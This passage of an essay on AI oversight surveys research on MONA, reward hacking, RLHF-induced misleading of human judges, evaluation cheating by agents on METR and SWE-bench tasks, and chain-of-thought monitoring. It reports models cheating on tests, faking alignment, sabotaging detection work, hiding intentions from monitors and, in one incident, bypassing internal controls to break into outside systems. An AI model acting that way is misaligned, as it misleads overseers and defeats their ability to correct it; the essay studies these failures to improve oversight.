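Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, pointed out that if the rater in the programming task checks only whether tests are correct, an easy test gets the same reward as a hard one, so MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer hard tests. The same would happen in the sensor example if the head of security rated both first steps 0.6. Lindner, a co-author of the paper, told Filan (2025) that the rater probably preferred thorough tests a little, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team hadn't run the experiment with a rater that judged correctness alone. Lindner thought the imperfect rater was a fair model of a person who can't say exactly what is wrong with a set of tests but finds it strange that they all have the same answer.

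MONA works only if the first step of a hack looks at least slightly worse to the judge than an honest step. Lindner expects that it usually will, because preparations for a hack tend to look odd for the task. He accepts that a very capable system might find ways to make them look good, but nothing in training would encourage it to look for a plan whose reward comes only later.

Filan also raised an objection from an essay by the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer who rates an action by imagining the future can imagine it wrongly. In Ngo's example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines a finished book that sells well, without noticing that the book is heading towards propaganda for AI. The AI then earns approval for the start of a bad long-term plan, even though training doesn't reward it for anything that happens later. The head of security could similarly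 approve the first of several changes because she imagines a quieter network, without asking why it would be quieter.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede in *MONA*, a post about the paper, that there are "no guarantees", since the path to a disastrous hack might look best to people at every step. An agent might also acquire goals that training never rewarded and use a single step to commit its later selves to them.

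### A repetition and a weaker overseer

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the camera experiment and began to test how its results depend on the source of approval. He confirmed from the original team's released data that a small neural network trained in the ordinary way had blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and done the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. He didn't repeat the full training, so this is not an independent replication.

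Heath then replaced perfect approval with learned approval. He trained one classifier to predict whether a move belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to hacking, and used the difference as the reward. The best run had no hacking, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that a program that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. His training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, and most used a single random starting point. Longer runs might bring back the skill or the hacking. His overseer also learned from labelled examples of the hack, which a real overseer would not have.

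No one has yet shown that MONA keeps its safety and most of its skill with a realistic overseer on a long task.

### Ought's proposal and Byrnes's objections

The idea behind MONA predates the paper. In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research organization, published a post called *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They contrasted systems that people build from understandable steps and supervise step by step with systems that developers optimize end to end for a final result. They preferred the first kind for two main reasons. Supervising steps lets people use AI where results come too late or not at all, as in long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research. It also avoids training powerful systems to push up a measure by whatever means work. They also worried about timing, because once an industry has settled on one way of building systems,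 it is hard to change.

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examined a stricter version in his 2023 essay *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*. In this version, a supervisor rates each small piece of work by how good it looks to her, and nobody revises the rating after seeing the results. Byrnes agreed that this removes an AI's incentive to seize control of its future rewards, but he had two main doubts. First, training shapes what a system wants but doesn't determine it exactly, so a system could come to care about the long term even though it was never rewarded for long-term results. Second, he expected a heavy loss of ability, because people and machines learn a great deal by trying things and seeing what works, and a supervisor who never uses results can't pass that on.

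Byrnes later asked under the MONA post whether this was the same idea, and a co-author replied that it was and that he had probably got it from Christiano, directly or through his writing. The idea is close to Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents. The co-author said the paper was meant to state the idea precisely, separate it from the other things called process supervision, and test it. One of those things is marking steps while still giving early steps credit for later rewards, and the loan experiment shows that this can teach an agent to hide its reasons.

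The paper's only answer to Byrnes's doubt about goals is to remove the reward. It answers his doubt about ability only in part. The theorem shows that an agent can outdo its expert, and the hidden tests show a gain, but in a case where results were misleading. Where results are reliable, nothing in the paper contradicts Byrnes, and DeepSeek-R1 is evidence for his view.

### A winning record in Go

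A program trained on results can have a hidden weakness, even when the results are as reliable as those of Go. KataGo, an open-source Go program, trained on wins and losses until it was far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The second program didn't play Go well, but it lured KataGo into serious blunders. Its best-known strategy tempts KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo then fails to defend.

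The trick also worked against other superhuman programs that the attacker had never played. Human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, reportedly won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program this way.

Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted even after KataGo's developers had trained the program against the attack. In a 2024 follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on positions from the attack, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each learned from the other, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful attacks belonged to the same family of ring-shaped traps.

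KataGo won its games without hacking its reward. An overseer can fully check who won a game, but she can't judge a way of playing from games against opponents that never tried the trap. Likewise, a year without incidents doesn't show how the company network's filter rules would perform against an intruder who had studied them. Understanding might have helped with KataGo, because people who grasp how the trap works can look for it, though its developers knew about the trap and still couldn't train the weakness away.

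### What a model learns from cheating

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied what else a model learns when its training rewards hacks. They started with a language model that had learned only to predict text. They taught it some ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by adding documents about them to its training or by mentioning them in its prompt. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on programming environments that Anthropic had actually used and that they knew allowed these cheats. The cheats made the automatic check report success although the program didn't work.

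The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also did worse on tests unrelated to cheating at code, showing behaviors that the training had not rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with people who had malicious aims, and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

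Rewarding a false success may therefore do more damage than teaching the model one bad habit. If the finding holds more widely, every mistaken approval in training also influences what kind of agent the model becomes. However, the researchers chose environments with known loopholes and told the model how to exploit them, so the study shows what can follow once a model learns to hack but doesn't measure how often that happens in ordinary training.

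After the standard remedy, further training on people's ratings of conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. An overseer who tested it only by talking to it would have seen nothing wrong. Three things helped, including preventing the hacking and using a wider range of situations in the safety training.

The last was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It went on cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The researchers think a model that cheats against its instructions learns that it is a system that does forbidden things, while one that cheats with permission has no reason to learn this. If they are right, the damage depends partly on how the model interprets the reward, and the overseer's score alone can't convey the intended meaning.

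## Experiments on how well people recognize good results

If rewarding false successes can change a model's behaviour far beyond the task, it matters how often people mistake a bad result for a good one. Outcome-based endorsement assumes that people rarely make this mistake.

### Approval without improvement

Developers call training on people's ratings, or on a model's predictions of them, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what this training does to the people who judge the answers. They used two tasks:

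- **Reading.** The model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story or article and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could look at the text.
- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could write tests and run it.

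Judges assessed the same model before and after approval training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version they saw, and were paid more for correct decisions. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two rewards, one learned from people's ratings of similar arguments and one from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had noticed that judges wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests.

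| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate than before. In the second row, judges were wrong more often than chance. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't careless. In the reading task, judges also became completely certain of more wrong answers.

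The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Judges had been combining some understanding of the code with some testing, but they stopped trying to follow it and relied on their tests, and training had rewarded the model for passing tests like theirs. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the judge's first test.

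### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training program cut each text off so early that, in about 87% of cases, the remaining part didn't contain enough information for the reading model to know the answer. The model that supplied the rewards had no access to the text, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right.

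Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading setups with a newer model, full texts instead of truncated ones, and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they truncated the texts again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They found that the code for the programming experiment had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't repeat that experiment. They also didn't test any human judges.

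Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that many companies also cut off long texts, and that hiding the text from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long document. But the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its training as standard practice.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models, at least to the extent that Wen and colleagues measured. But their judges still approved most of the reading model's wrong answers, even with the text in front of them and money at stake. An overseer should worry about that however the model became persuasive, and the critics accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

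### Approval that doesn't last

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar gap between approval and quality in a shopping setting. Training on approval raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to above 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

*RLHS* (2025) describes an experiment in which people took a model's advice on what to buy, learned how the purchase turned out, and decided whether to keep or return it. Before learning the outcome, they were slightly happier with a model trained on immediate approval than with one trained on feedback that accounts for later consequences. Afterward, their satisfaction with the first model fell sharply, and their satisfaction with the second fell less.

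This is evidence for judging by results, as long as they come soon and are not hidden from the judge, as they were with the disabled alarm.

People may not even have a firm opinion to give. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked people to choose between unfamiliar texts, then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate experiment, Wu corrupted the preference data used to train reward models. It took corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the strength of the reward signal, but the usual accuracy score barely changed, so developers relying on that score would have missed the damage.

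### Training solutions to be checkable

Wen's programming judges lost the ability to follow the code, a kind of loss that a team at OpenAI had already tried to prevent in simple mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on primary-school word problems, rewarding only correct solutions. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its writing became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

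The team then trained two models against each other in rounds:

1. A small model, the *verifier*, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the *prover*, plays one of two roles. As the helpful prover, it tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it tries to write incorrect ones that do.
3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

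The prover's reward depends on *s*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for its batch. If *s* is zero or less, the reward is −1. Otherwise the reward is *s* if the solution suits the prover's role and −*s* if it doesn't. For example, a wrong solution with *s* = 0.8 earns 0.8 for the sneaky prover and −0.8 for the helpful one.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover solved more problems, and by the end contractors could judge its solutions as well as those of the original, weaker model. But it still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. They think developers might reduce it by having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution for people to check.

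Training against a small verifier also seems to produce a model that is better at fooling people in a hurry. In a pilot study that the team says had design flaws, contractors found it harder to spot the sneaky prover's mistakes as the rounds went on. The team knew the correct answer to every training problem and used a single, easy set of problems, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when nobody has the answers.

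### Help from a second voice

In theory, a judge with help from an opposing expert can decide questions that she couldn't decide alone. Experiments with human judges have had mixed results, according to Kirchner and colleagues' review. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates between people didn't make judges with limited time more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between models helped non-expert judges even though the models were trained only to be persuasive.

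Most of this work used reading questions from the same collection as Wen's, and the debaters mainly supported their answers with verified quotations from the text. Their advantage over the judge was therefore access to the text, not better reasoning. An overseer whose agent reasons better than she does has a harder problem, since she may not be able to tell what a true quotation implies.

Wen's judges assessed one-sided arguments that could contain invented evidence, and they became more certain of wrong answers. In Hong and Roth's study, a model's explanations also raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. The experiments differ too much for a clean comparison, but I think help is more likely to improve a judge's accuracy when it gives her something she can check herself and someone has a reason to point out errors. A persuasive argument that she can't check may raise only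 her confidence.

Critique of scientific papers is a more realistic test. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They judged that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct, so a reader would still need to know enough to reject nearly one in five. AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, much more often than human reviewers. This matters for iterated amplification because the overseer's assistants are copies of a single model and may all miss the same fault.

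When the AI conference AAAI added AI reviews to its peer review process, 53.9% of the people surveyed called them useful, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed how they evaluated or interpreted the paper. The survey can't show whether those changes made anyone's judgement more accurate.

### Experts who knew the question

Reviewers of research have no answer key, which makes their position more like an overseer's. They have often relied on signs of effort instead. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers should mostly ignore polished prose, because AI can now supply it on demand and it no longer separates good work from bad. Reviewers were inconsistent even before AI could do this. When the AI conference NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

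Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for judges who would be harder to impress. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each one. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

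The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped their better ideas after small, weak tests and then reported the failures as findings. In one case, the agent tried a few signals inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Repeating one experiment with a different model and different software led to similar problems.

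The agents had also asked AI tools to review their drafts. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. But it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the AI reviewers recognized quality or would have rejected any paper.

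The same limit applies to the human experts. They knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They explained their rejections in detail, but we can't tell from two bad papers whether they would have recognized a good answer they would never have thought of, which is the case Dai and Christiano disagreed about.

### More code than people can read

Few overseers can spend days on each decision. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 196,212 *pull requests*, or proposed changes to code, from 802 developers. The company measured output by the number of pull requests merged into its code, and reached its target after ten months.

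The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Applied to a starting volume of 100 pull requests, these figures give:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
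| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| With human approval but no comment, or no human review | 61 | 245 |
| With no human review at all | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that went through without a human comment roughly quadrupled. The share of pull requests that received automated reviews rose from about 19% to about 84%.

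The company's outcome measures did not worsen. The rate at which engineers merged changes stayed roughly stable, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, and that a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient.

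Reversal rates have a similar weakness, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change. If fewer people read the code, a low reversal rate could mean that the code is good or that no one has found its faults yet. He and colleagues studied one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, and its engineers may have used AI mainly for safer changes. Their study is stronger evidence of what happens to reviewers than to code.

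### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Another response to unreliable judges is to interpret their feedback differently. In an early experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people rated videos of it. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but raters gave it a high rating because they thought it had grasped the ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré propose treating a rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. The high rating would then teach the system that grasping is good, without rewarding it for holding its hand in front of the ball.

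They describe each behaviour by a list of *features*, such as how far the hand grasped the ball. The person attaches a value to each feature, written as a list *R*. If λ is the list of features the behaviour really has and ε the list the person believes it has, then

true value = λ · *R* and rating = ε · *R*,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Someone who knows ε can work backwards from the ratings to *R*, then use λ to calculate the true value.

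Suppose the head of security cares about two features, thefts stopped and sensors bypassed, which she values at 1 and −5.

| Proposed rules | Real features λ | Features she believes in ε | Her rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rules | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Rules that secretly bypass a sensor | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | −5 |
| Rules that openly bypass a sensor | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −5 | −5 |

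Ordinary training rewards the first two sets of rules equally. From those two ratings and the belief model, the system can infer that she values stopping thefts at 1, but not how she feels about bypassing sensors, because she never believed that anyone had done it. With the third rating, the system can work out that the secret bypass is worth −5. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs across everything she sees cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

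To do the calculation, someone or some program must know that the second set of rules bypasses a sensor, which the head of security has missed, and must have a good account of her beliefs. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify the facts or her beliefs exactly, and suggest using the internal representations of large AI models instead. They offer theory and worked examples but no experiment. If the method works, it would make her mistakes less harmful in training, but it wouldn't help her decide whether to install the rules today.

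### How much of recognition is understanding

The shoppers in *RLHS* could recognize a bad purchase without understanding why the assistant had recommended it, because they had the item and knew what they had wanted from it. The other judges often needed some understanding. Programmers who could read the code found the function with the mistake, and the researchers who rejected the agents' papers could say which conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. Such understanding is part of being able to explain why something works, but it concerns the product and not the system that made it. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that a readable solution lets people check the answer without knowing how the model reached it.

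Rejecting a result usually takes less understanding than approving it. One broken step is enough to reject a proof or a plan, but an overseer who approves is trusting that no broken steps remain, so her approval is only as reliable as her ability to notice them. Suppose one program in five is faulty and a judge approves every correct one. Wen and colleagues found that judges approved 29.6% of wrong programs before the model's training and 47.9% after it. At those rates, about 7% of the programs the judge approves would be faulty before training and about 11% after, even though the share of faulty programs stays at one in five.

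To judge the four hundred filter rules by their results, the head of security would need the alarm count, a record of where the traffic goes, and tests the agent couldn't have predicted. She would also need enough time to read what her assistants find, and at least one critic who isn't a copy of the agent. She wouldn't need to know why the rules stop thieves, but she would have to understand how the alarm figures are produced, at least well enough to rule out a disabled alarm.

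## Observations of AI agents in use

People who test AI agents can't take a score at face value. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from one set of attempts.

### One model, three scores

METR gives an agent software tasks and compares its successes with the time each task takes a person. METR uses more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Agents tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so METR can estimate a model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

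GPT-5.6 Sol passed some tasks by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how it scores the attempts that involved cheating.

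| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempts out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model wasn't far ahead of others.

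Suppose an agent tries ten tasks that would each take a person a day. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (four out of seven) if the evaluator drops the cheating attempts. Its time horizon is therefore shorter than a day under the first rule and longer than a day under the other two. Dropping the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

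An evaluator can't apply any of these rules until she has looked at how the agent reached each result. If she checks only whether the tests passed, she unknowingly counts every cheat as a success. Even for its lowest figure, METR counted any cheat it missed as an honest success.

### Tests that reject correct work

A check can also reject good results. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, takes its problems from the history of open-source projects. The agent gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before the fix. Its changes must pass hidden tests taken from the human developers' fix. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

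OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tests or descriptions:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests looked for a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. A correct solution that used another name failed.
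- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't ask for. One original fix had dealt with three bugs, and the agent received a description of only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, so faults are probably less common among the other 362. Even if those had none, about 16% of the whole set would still be faulty.

The engineers also found that GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so a model could pass by relying on memory instead of skill.

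OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and that engineers working in parallel found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, describes a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two estimates are roughly compatible, since OpenAI's also includes tasks whose tests let incomplete work pass.

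The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-based review. This gap is a concern for overseers who use AI assistants to check their tests.

Models could also look up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes came from finding the existing fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

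If Cursor had counted the copied fixes as failures, the score would have been about 32%. The model could evidently solve many of those tasks without copying, so METR's usual rule may also understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. The surest way to find out is to close the loophole and rerun the tasks. These figures are second-hand, and Cursor sells its own model, though that model's score fell by a similar amount.

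### A million lines accepted mostly on tests

Anthropic bought Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, in December 2025. In May 2026, Bun's developers merged a version translated, mostly by AI, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that the change was nearly a million lines of code and that the existing tests passed on every supported platform. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days and cost $165,000 in model use. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read the change.

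Translating a program is a favourable case for approving work by its results, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. But in Bun (2026), Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, gives a reason for the translation that also shows the limits of testing. Bun kept crashing and leaking memory, often because code used memory after another part of the program had released it. Such bugs kept getting in even though the developers already ran their tests with a memory-error detector on every change and fed the program random inputs around the clock.

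Rust's compiler rejects most code with this kind of fault, except in passages that programmers mark as unsafe. Its guarantee against those faults doesn't depend on which inputs someone tried. The compiler doesn't check whether the new program otherwise behaves like the old one, so the developers had to rely mainly on their tests for that.

According to Techzine, critics complained that someone had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass, and that users were finding bugs the Zig version didn't have. The developers said they had repaired unreliable tests, so a changed test isn't necessarily a weaker one. Someone would have to read the changes to know whether the tests were weakened.

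Lockwood found that Bun still hadn't released the new version by 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge. Between 9 July and that day, the number of open pull requests from Bun's automated account rose from 1,277 to 2,475. In Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a user lists a series of missed release dates up to 17 August. The delay suggests that the developers needed more than a passing test suite before releasing the program. But Lockwood and Piirainen are both critics, and many of the open requests may fix bugs that predate the translation. Nobody can tell how the Zig version would have done over the same months.

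### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. An overseer can't review 10,000 lines of code written by a model that programs better than they do, but a second model can read the first one's reasoning and flag a plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often stated such plans openly. Reading the chain of thought has become the main practical way to find out why an agent did something.

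Reading an agent's reasoning gives an overseer only part of the understanding she might want. If the network agent writes that its new rules route traffic around the sensors, the head of security can reject them without studying all four hundred. If the agent believes its rules will stop thieves, its reasoning may still not show her whether they will. Reading the reasoning mainly helps with informed oversight, because it can show her what the agent knows and intends.

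In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model in training whenever its reasoning showed a plan to cheat. The model learned to hide its intentions, and most of the misbehaviour continued. OpenAI therefore advises developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's reasoning. In the MONA loan experiment, too, a model learned to satisfy a monitor while continuing the behaviour the monitor was meant to prevent.

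Even without that mistake, monitoring a model's reasoning may become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding that merely telling Astra about a monitor could make it write much less. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring "progressively diminishing".

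OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra is better behaved overall, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Weaker monitoring makes that comparison harder to interpret. Suppose each model misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's. Astra would get half as many flags for the same amount of misbehaviour. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because OpenAI's monitors also have access to actions and its other tests favoured Astra. METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could be a reason for more concern, since models might have learned to avoid detection.

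### Rules that combine the standards

Since 2026, OpenAI's rules have used all these kinds of evidence together. In other industries, developers of dangerous systems write a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents bypassed internal controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a leading model continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

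OpenAI's proposed rules use results to train the model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should check training tasks for faults, by hand and with AI agents, and penalize models that exploit the tasks. The automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. Separate monitors watch for misbehaviour and can alert a person on call. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, any of them should be able to veto the run, and a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

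The managers' approval is foresight-based, since they must decide whether a run is safe enough before it continues. But they approve the whole run, and nobody has to understand each strategy the model learns. Their forecast can only be as good as the tests and monitoring behind it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the earlier tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Waiting for results worked there because the company could stop and repair the system.

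OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI relies more on containment during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave, and trains its leading models without live internet access. Containment makes a mistaken approval less harmful, so developers can learn from results that would be too risky to allow in the outside world.

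### Who chooses what outsiders see

Most of these observations come from companies reporting on their own systems. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour, including models that hid mistakes from users. An incident doesn't have to cause harm or show a wider pattern to be included, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI said the reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. The public also doesn't see every case, since OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

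Outside evaluators face limits too. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes how OpenAI gave four outside organizations deeper access in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it if they had. A lack of known attempts would be reassuring only if monitors could have detected them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

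Even with independent access, these observations would lack a comparison group. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differ in ability and training as well as in how openly they reason, so comparing their records can't show which standard of approval is safer. To test that, developers would have to give the same agent the same work, randomly assign the tasks to different approval rules, and look for harm by a method that doesn't depend on either rule. Cursor's experiment comes closest because it ran the same tasks with and without access to the answers, but no overseer had to decide whether to approve anything.
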